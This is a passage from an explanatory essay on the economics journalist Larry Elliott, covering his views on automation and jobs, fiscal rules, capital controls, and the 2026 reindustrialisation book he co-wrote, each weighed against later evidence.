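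Elliott's real-world example was the cash machine. The number of American bank tellers doubled between 1970 and 2010 because cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Readers of the blog replied that online banking was already closing branches in Britain. The number of American tellers has fallen by about a third since 2010, which supports their point.

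So far Elliott has been right about the number of jobs. About 32 million people were in work in Britain when his column appeared and about 34 million in 2025. But the population grew at about the same rate, and the share of working-age people with a job stayed at around 75 per cent.

### Who owns the machines

Elliott wrote about remedies early in 2018, after Amazon opened a shop without cashiers in Seattle. tutor2u's *Plan now because robots will take our jobs* (2018) reports that he saw the shop as a sign of things to come and thought automation unstoppable. Attempts to retrain workers had mostly failed, so he suggested a citizens' wealth fund, which would hold shares on behalf of the public, including in the industries that automated most. In the invented example, a fund that owned a quarter of the businesses collecting the missing £160,000 would be entitled to £40,000 of it.

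The tutor2u blogger found this a bit too interventionist. Paying for the shares is a more practical difficulty. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, but Britain spent its oil revenue as it came in. In the 1980s Sweden used a levy on profits to buy shares for funds that the unions largely controlled, but a centre-right government abolished the funds soon after winning the 1991 election. Retraining remains the more conventional answer. In *Can AI make cutlery?*, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, still called investment in skills essential, while admitting that the effects of AI on jobs were uncertain.

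The shop is hard to reconcile with the previous August's column. Cashiers are badly paid and use their eyes and hands all day, so by Joshi's reasoning their jobs should have been safe. But the cameras were less capable than the publicity suggested. Amazon acknowledged in 2024 that people still checked a minority of purchases when the system could not tell what a customer had taken.

In October 2018 Elliott attacked the World Bank over its annual report, *World Development Report 2019* (2019), which found fears about robots taking jobs to be, on balance, unfounded. The report expected technology to create jobs and raise productivity. According to RSM's *Why the World Bank’s Future of Work report has sparked a debate* (2018), a business school blog post, Elliott read the report as telling politicians to "get out of the way" of private companies. He argued that automation would raise productivity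 but lower wages, so the owners of the robots would gain and workers would lose. Elliott and the World Bank were partly arguing about different things. The World Bank was mainly answering people who feared that jobs would disappear, and Elliott had said a year earlier that jobs would not disappear.

### Wages and interest rates after 2017

The forecast of low interest rates held for nearly five years, until the Bank of England raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023. Wage growth was not weak either. Wren-Lewis (2026) notes in *Pre-emptive monetary policy* that British wages were still rising at around 6 per cent a year at the beginning of 2025.

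Elliott could not have foreseen the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, which did much to push up prices, and wages lagged behind prices for much of 2022 and 2023. But Wren-Lewis thinks a large part of the rise in wage growth may have come from the labour market itself. In 2022 unemployment reached record lows and employers had almost 1.3 million vacancies. Pay rose quickly when workers were scarce, as the Phillips curve predicts, so the relationship Elliott thought had broken down was apparently only dormant.

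By November 2026 private-sector pay was growing at just above 3 per cent, closer to what he expected. But the Bank was raising rates again because the war with Iran had made energy more expensive. The predicted borrowing spree did not happen either, and British household debt has fallen relative to income since 2017.

Critics had reason to doubt the theory at the time. Five months before Elliott's column, Prospect's *Droids won't steal your job; they could make you rich* (2017) argued that a robot revolution would show up as soaring productivity and heavy business investment, neither of which Britain had. Adam Corlett's *‘The rise of the robots’ and ‘productivity pessimism’ can’t both be right* (2017), written for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, made a similar argument.

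This objection to Elliott's argument holds even when people move from analysis to less productive work such as waiting at tables, as the invented example shows. If the ten analysts together produced £500,000 of output, the software now produces the same amount, and the twelve people in cafés and bars add at least the £240,000 they earn. Output per worker has risen from £50,000 to nearly £62,000. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, productivity would have risen even though the new jobs were worse. But British output per hour had barely grown for a decade, so something else was probably holding wages down. Even now, Wren-Lewis puts productivity growth at only around 1 per cent a year.

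### Middle-income jobs since 2017

According to *Don't blame the robots*, a paper from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, hollowing out should show up in the figures as a fall in both employment and pay in middle-skill jobs relative to higher- and lower-skill jobs.

Britain since 2017 fits this only in part. The lowest-paid workers have gained on the middle, but mostly because governments raised the main minimum wage from £7.50 an hour in 2017 to £12.21 in 2025, which was unrelated to robots. Professional jobs have grown faster than bar work. Computers are also not the only cause of hollowing out. Siegel, whose research Elliott used, and the economist Zsófia Bárány have argued that it began in America in the 1950s, as employment moved from manufacturing to services.

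Early evidence on the current generation of AI is mixed. The Spectator Australia's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) reports a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms, in which those that adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire. However, growing firms may be more likely to buy new technology, and the hiring figure does not measure whether the new jobs are better or worse than the old ones. Researchers at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs. In *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?* (2026), Ruth Curtice noted "worrying upticks in youth unemployment" in Britain, but AI may not be the cause, because employers there also faced a higher minimum wage and a rise in payroll tax in 2025.

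These losses do not look much like the ones Elliott described, because a junior programmer is at the bottom of a well-paid profession, not in the middle of the income scale. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) discusses the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired under Barack Obama. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. He also believes that AI could do 95 per cent of his own first job there, which was largely analysis and short memos, but not the chair's job of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people. Furman thinks that AI threatens mathematicians more than academics in many other disciplines.

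Moravec's paradox has therefore held up better than the conclusion Joshi and Elliott drew from it. Machines have become very good at logic, and many people who do logic for a living earn far more than middling wages. Autor's line between routine work and problem-solving has also blurred, because AI can now solve many problems for which nobody ever wrote down rules. Some of Furman's colleagues are protected by the amount of time they spend dealing with other people, not by physical skill or intelligence.

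### The conversation with Richard Murphy

Elliott returned to the subject in October 2025 in a recorded conversation with Murphy, his old ally from the Green New Deal Group. Murphy published a summary, not a transcript, on his blog, Tax Research UK. He agrees with Elliott about most of this, so it can be hard to tell whose wording it is.

According to the summary, new technology in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries raised living standards for millions because power was also spreading. More people could vote, unions grew strong, taxes became progressive and governments built up public services. Elliott believes those conditions are missing today, and that AI could destroy secure middle-income jobs while the gains go to a small group of corporate owners.

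The timing of the Engels pause is a problem for this history. Wages started to keep pace with productivity soon after 1850, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, unions had fewer than a million members until the late 1880s, and Britain had no graduated income tax until 1909. These changes came too late to have ended the pause, although they probably helped to spread the gains more widely later. The comparison with today is also uneven, because Britain still has universal suffrage, progressive taxes and a large welfare state. Elliott's argument is strongest on unions, which have about half the members they had in 1979.

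Other economists also think the outcome depends on choices. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports the view that AI could bring back middle-skill jobs if people handle it well, or put whole sectors out of work as the mechanised mills did. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could bring about the better outcome by giving more workers the support they need to take on some of the decisions now made by doctors, lawyers and other experts, though he does not predict that it will. Elliott's fear about middle-income jobs assumes instead that employers will use AI mainly to replace people.

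Elliott's main concern was the same as in 2017, but his explanation had changed. In the robots column, he argued that the skills machines lack would determine which jobs survived, and he ended by proposing redistribution as a remedy. By 2025 his main reason for expecting a bad result was the balance of power between workers and owners. His 2018 columns on shared ownership and the World Bank fall somewhere between these two positions. Murphy's summary does not repeat the prediction that total employment would rise. This material covers jobs and the distribution of income, and does not indicate what Elliott thinks about other risks from AI, such as its use in weapons or the loss of human control over it.

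The other new element in 2025 was the suggestion that talk of a productivity renaissance might disguise a speculative bubble. Elliott thought that fund managers were more afraid of missing out than of a crash. The idea of a bubble is in slight tension with the fear for jobs, since software that can replace millions of salaried workers should be very valuable. Both could still be true. Investors in British railways lost heavily after the mania of the 1840s, but the railways still put the stagecoaches out of business. In *When AI unemployment and inflation collide* (Tax Research UK, January 2026), Murphy still warned of a bubble but acknowledged that share prices had already passed their peaks of late 2025.

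## After the editorship: rebuilding British industry, 2024 to 2026

Since leaving the economics desk, Elliott has argued mainly for reindustrialisation, a deliberate policy of rebuilding a country's manufacturing capacity. He has made the case in magazine essays, in the conversation with Murphy and in his seventh book, his first without Atkinson.

### Two essays for the New Statesman

In January 2025 the interest rates on British government bonds jumped, and commentators expected Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor, to cut spending or raise taxes to calm investors. In *What the left gets wrong about Rachel Reeves*, Elliott (2025) criticised some of her decisions, especially means-testing pensioners' winter fuel payments. But he attributed most of the rise to America, where strong growth and Donald Trump's plans for tariffs had made investors less hopeful of interest-rate cuts. He argued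 that austerity would be self-defeating, because taking spending power out of a weak economy could cause a recession and leave a larger deficit. He asked the left to give Reeves more than six months.

He also expected the economy to improve soon, because wages were rising faster than prices and the Bank of England would cut rates. His forecast was about half right. Growth picked up early in 2025 and the Bank cut its rate four times that year, but unemployment rose above 5 per cent.

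His second essay, in February, asked why Thatcherism still limited economic thinking even though it was dead as an ideology. Elliott described a "Long Seventies" running from 1969, when Harold Wilson's government failed to reform the trade unions, to the miners' defeat in 1985. Three programmes competed then: the post-war settlement, Benn's plan for state ownership and tariffs, and the right's plan for privatisation and deregulation. The right won, and Elliott thinks politicians have barely debated the alternatives since. He wanted more investment, a well-funded industrial strategy, stronger unions and a Green New Deal.

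The essay overstates how closed the argument was. By then the government had legislated to renationalise the train companies, had set up a state energy company and was taking a workers' rights bill through Parliament. Elliott's better complaint, from the January essay, was that Labour wanted to revive the economy on the cheap.

He also remarked in passing that flexible labour markets had made workers so cheap that employers had little reason to buy new equipment. Suppose a machine costs £30,000 a year to own and run, and does one person's job. An employer would buy it to replace a worker paid £35,000 but not one paid £25,000. In 2017 Elliott had worried about nearly the opposite, that machines were already pushing people into worse jobs. The figures support his newer view. Whitton, in *The Singapore Test*, puts Britain at 0.12 robots for every ten manufacturing workers, slightly below the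 world average and far below Singapore's 0.8. But that view creates a problem for Elliott, because the stronger unions and higher wages he wants would speed up the automation he fears.

### Fiscal rules

By October 2025 he had lost patience with Reeves's fiscal rules, the limits a government sets on its own borrowing or debt. Her main rule required taxes to cover day-to-day spending within four years. According to Tax Research UK, Elliott thought raising taxes to meet it would weaken an already weak economy for the sake of a forecast that was mostly "guesswork".

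The guesswork is a problem because small errors can exceed the margin for meeting the target. The government expected to collect roughly £1.4 trillion in 2029–30, so a 1 per cent error would be about £14 billion, more than the £9.9 billion margin Reeves left herself in her first Budget. In the autumn of 2025 many outside economists expected her to miss the target by £20 billion or more, but the final forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), before any new measures, showed her meeting it by about £4 billion. She still announced tax rises worth £26 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly to cover the cost of abandoning welfare cuts and partly to widen the margin.

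Elliott's suggested replacements are less convincing. He proposed targets for child poverty, inequality, climate and full employment, which official statisticians already measure. These are reasons to spend, but they do not help a chancellor decide how much to borrow. He would probably reply with the argument he took from Keynes in January, that if governments look after the economy, the public finances will look after themselves. That works best in a deep slump, but in late 2025 unemployment was about 5 per cent and inflation was well above target, so extra borrowing might have raised prices as much as output.

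Wren-Lewis (2026), in *Populist tendencies on the UK left, and the puzzle that never was*, defends the OBR against critics on the left who call it undemocratic. He points out that it only produces a forecast and does not choose the fiscal rules or how a government meets them. He compares the attacks on it to the Brexit campaign's attacks on economists. Most of this does not apply to Elliott, who told Murphy that the OBR was only doing what politicians had asked of it.

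They do disagree about the rule itself. In *The Big Picture for the forthcoming UK Budget*, Wren-Lewis (2026) calls the current balance, the gap between taxes and day-to-day spending, the key measure for "the sensible fiscal rule". Because this measure leaves out investment, a government can meet the rule while borrowing to build power lines or buy a steelworks, the kind of borrowing Elliott most wants. Reeves's second rule, that debt must fall as a share of national income, was the bigger obstacle to his plans.

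### The Bank of England and capital controls

Elliott complains that the Bank of England has one main target, 2 per cent inflation, and one main tool, interest rates, which cannot increase the supply of gas or grain. He told Murphy that prices soared after 2021 because of Russia's war and broken supply chains, and that raising rates only hurt firms and households. He thinks cheap Chinese imports had earlier kept inflation low and made the Bank look more effective than it was.

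Elliott is right that a higher interest rate does nothing about a gas shortage. The usual defence of raising rates is that it stops one jump in prices from setting off further rounds of wage and price rises. British inflation had reached 5.5 per cent in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, although gas was already expensive. Pay was still rising quickly at the start of 2025, so the Bank of England had some reason to worry about more than fuel prices.

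Elliott had a stronger case about hedge funds and money market funds, which he expects to cause the next crisis. In September 2022 the Bank of England had to buy government bonds urgently because pension funds had used borrowed money to bet on them. He called this part of finance the Bank's blind spot, but that is too strong because the Bank has since run a large test of how such funds would behave under stress.

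Elliott's case for capital controls had changed little since the Green New Deal. He told Murphy that after 1945 the controls let governments pursue industrial strategies without fear of speculative attack. But his January essay listed the devaluations of 1949 and 1967 and the sterling crisis of 1976 as defeats the markets had inflicted on Labour. Britain had capital controls during all three. Importers could pay foreign suppliers early and exporters could delay bringing their earnings home, so money left through ordinary trade. Controls may have made the crises slower or rarer, but they did not prevent them.

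He answered the objection that capital controls are politically out of the question by saying they are "impossible until the moment they become inevitable", as Trump's tariffs had been. Tariffs show that governments can break with free trade, but a country that relies on foreigners to finance its deficits takes a bigger risk by restricting capital than by taxing imports.

### *Reindustrialise Britain*

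*Reindustrialise Britain* (Lapavitsas, Elliott and Nicholls, 2026), a 224-page book that Polity published in September 2026, brought these ideas together. Costas Lapavitsas is a professor of economics at SOAS, University of London, and Doug Nicholls led the General Federation of Trade Unions until 2023. The book is almost certainly the one Murphy announced in 2025 as *Making Good*, which had the same three authors and much the same programme, including nationalisation, capital controls and moving pension funds' money back into Britain.

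Lapavitsas set out the argument in two articles of his own. In the online magazine UnHerd, Lapavitsas (2026) wrote that Britain consumes on credit because it no longer makes enough to pay its way. National saving, after allowing for worn-out buildings and machines, had been negative for nearly two decades. He thinks manufacturing matters more than its size suggests because machines raise productivity faster there than in most services, and because each factory also supports suppliers and hauliers. He named four tests of a serious government:

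- a target for manufacturing's share of the economy, with a costed investment programme and a public investment bank;
- targeted capital controls;
- trade rules that protect new industries, using the freedom Brexit gave Britain;
- a national plan for training and apprenticeships.

Some of the trade measures did not need Brexit. The EU imposes anti-dumping duties, and introduced its carbon border charge before Britain.

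The productivity part of the diagnosis also soon looked out of date. Lapavitsas wrote that output per hour had been almost flat since the financial crisis and that the gap with France, Germany and America was widening. Wren-Lewis reports that British statisticians now appear to have overestimated the hours people worked. On the new figures, productivity growth since 2007 has been unspectacular but no worse than in most other countries, and the gap was not growing, at least before Brexit. This weakens the claim that Britain is a special failure more than it weakens the case for investment, because Britain still has a lot of catching up to do.

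In *A hollowed-out economy*, a review for the Catholic weekly The Tablet, Christopher Bray wrote that the book convinces the reader only that its authors want more power for trade unions, which he would welcome. Murphy is friendlier in his endorsement on the book's sales page, but he says readers need not agree with everything in it.

Unions are central to the plan. In *Britain needs reindustrialisation, and that means rebuilding labour power*, Lapavitsas wants them on the boards of companies that receive public money, and expects them to win higher wages as productivity rises. He argues that factories make workers easier to organise by bringing many of them together. That was true of the car plants of the 1970s. But today manufacturing workers are less likely to belong to a union than employees generally, and the strongest unions are in the public sector, so new factories alone would not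 restore union power.

### Why Britain lost its factories

In the same article, Lapavitsas says that manufacturing fell from almost 30 per cent of national output in 1979 to just over 8 per cent, and from 6.8 million jobs to 2.6 million. He blames political choices that began with Margaret Thatcher, not "inevitable technological change". Those choices were letting capital leave, neglecting public investment and favouring the City of London.

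This is mostly wrong as an explanation of the lost jobs. The Adam Smith Institute's *Why bother to reindustrialise the country?*, a free-market reply to the idea, points out that manufacturing output is only slightly below its record high. If 2.6 million people make at least as much as 6.8 million did in 1979, each makes at least 2.6 times as much on average. Rising productivity also makes manufactured goods cheaper relative to services such as haircuts or childcare, which lowers manufacturing's share of national output even when factories produce the same quantity.

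Researchers studying rich countries have reached a similar conclusion. In the late 1990s Robert Rowthorn and Ramana Ramaswamy, writing for the International Monetary Fund, found that most deindustrialisation came from faster productivity growth in manufacturing than in services and from changes in what people bought as they grew richer. Trade with poorer countries explained less than a fifth of it. Their data ended before China's export boom. Autor and two colleagues later attributed about a quarter of the fall in American factory jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, a large share that still leaves most of the fall to other causes.

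Lapavitsas has a better case about output. The British economy has more than doubled since 1979 while manufacturing output has grown little, and imports have met much of the extra demand for goods. If factories had doubled their output at today's productivity, they would employ about 5.2 million people. Automation cannot explain why output did not double, because it lets a factory make more with the same staff.

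It also cannot explain the early 1980s, when manufacturing output fell by about 15 per cent in two years. High interest rates and North Sea oil had pushed up the pound, which priced British exporters out of foreign markets. Ben Glover, writing in the New Statesman, blames Thatcher's monetary policy for the collapse. In *Manchesterism needs steel, not just services*, Glover (2026) argues that some deindustrialisation was inevitable, but not on Britain's scale, since many competitors kept more of their industry. Manufacturing still makes up around a fifth of the German economy, even though German firms use the same technology. In France and America its share is around a tenth, much closer to Britain's.

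The decline also lasted too long for one government to have caused it. Factory employment peaked in the 1960s, and more than a million factory jobs disappeared under New Labour, when the pound was strong again and Chinese imports were growing. Technology therefore accounts for most of the lost jobs, but policy strongly affected how quickly they went and how much industry Britain kept.

Lapavitsas nearly admits this himself. Later in the article he warns that AI could do to clerical work "what automation once did to the factory floor". In UnHerd he proposes retraining displaced office workers for guaranteed posts in growing industries, but those industries are automating too. Mason, who supports the general aim, says in *How to reindustrialise* that factory jobs are scarce because advanced manufacturing needs fewer workers and more robots.

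### What £1.4 trillion would buy

Lapavitsas and his co-authors estimate that raising manufacturing from 8 to 11 per cent of national output within a decade would take about £1.4 trillion of investment. Roughly three-fifths of that would be public, or £84 billion a year. This is a little under 3 per cent of national income, close to what the Green New Deal Group wanted in 2008, and would roughly double what the state now invests after depreciation.

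The target requires steep growth. If the whole economy grows by 1 per cent a year, manufacturing has to grow by about 52 per cent over the decade to reach 11 per cent of the economy. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the figure is about 68 per cent. Whitton says manufacturing grew by 12 per cent between 2015 and 2025. He still thinks a 50 per cent target is worth setting, and complains that politicians who talk about reindustrialising rarely name a number. The book does name one. However, a government can get closer to a target for manufacturing's share by letting the rest of the economy stagnate.

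The number of jobs this would create depends on how much machines raise output per worker. Suppose manufacturing output rises by half in ten years. If output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, the 2.6 million jobs become about 3.2 million. If it grows by 4 per cent a year, there are hardly any new jobs. In that case the investment might still be worth making for exports, defence or higher wages, but it would not employ many former clerks.

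The most radical part of the plan is how to pay for it. Lapavitsas wants the Bank of England to give up its independence, keep interest rates low and continue to hold the government bonds it bought after the financial crisis. He argues that bond investors cannot force a government into default if it borrows in its own currency and is willing to use its central bank. This is true, but they can sell the currency, which makes imports more expensive. Wren-Lewis thinks British borrowing costs are high mainly because investors expect more inflation in Britain than elsewhere. If so, a promise to keep rates low regardless of inflation would make them more nervous, and the government would soon need the capital controls. Lapavitsas also expects this, and regards the pressure from investors as a political attack by the City.

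He also cites the Netherlands, where public corporations have liabilities of nearly 80 per cent of national income without alarming investors. Those corporations borrow against their own revenues, however, and a new steelworks or training college may earn no revenue for years.

### Reindustrialisation under Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 after promising to reindustrialise Britain. In September, Future of the Left's *Reindustrialising Britain* (2026) collected essays on how to do it, including one by Elliott and others by the historian David Edgerton and the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik. The editors wanted to know which industries Britain should expand, how much protection those industries should get, and whether the aim was exports, security or good jobs.

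Some contributors do not share Elliott's enthusiasm for factories. Rodrik, in *Why Burnham should focus on the everyday economy*, agrees that the left should care more about production but would start with ordinary services. Edgerton, in *Why the Everyday Economy is the Innovation Labour Needs*, doubts that an industrial strategy for manufacturing will cure Britain's low productivity. The everyday economy, which includes transport, care, food supply and sewerage, is much larger than manufacturing. Services of all kinds make up about four-fifths of national output, so raising their productivity by 1 per cent adds as much as raising manufacturing's by 10 per cent. The case for factories is stronger on security than on growth, because Britain would need steel in a war and better services would not supply it.

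Burnham's plans partly overlap with the book's. In *Can Andy Burnham 'reindustrialise' Britain?*, Misra (2026) reports for Channel 4 News that the government wants to revive towns such as Blyth in Northumberland by combining older industries with clean energy and technology. Burnham also wants public bodies to buy more from British suppliers. Lapavitsas welcomes this and the plan to have public corporations run essential services, but thinks they do too little to rebuild manufacturing. Wilkes argues in *The industrial strategy*, written for the Institute for Government, that Burnham still has to decide the purpose of the strategy he inherited.

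Some Labour MPs want him to go faster. *Inside the Reindustrialisation Research Group* (Green, 2026) describes a group formed in July that wants a million new manufacturing jobs within ten years. *One Million Jobs* (2026), a report on the website of the group's convenor, Andy MacNae, estimates that this would take £645 billion of investment over the decade. That is less than half the book's figure, partly because Lapavitsas and his co-authors include repairs to Britain's infrastructure.

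The shared vocabulary does not mean that Elliott shaped the policy. As Burnham prepared to take office, Whitton named Elliott as someone trying to work out reindustrialisation in detail, but was "not sure how influential" such thinkers were with the incoming team. Whitton had heard that Ed Miliband's circle and the economist Jim O'Neill had more influence. O'Neill is relaxed about Britain specialising even more in services.
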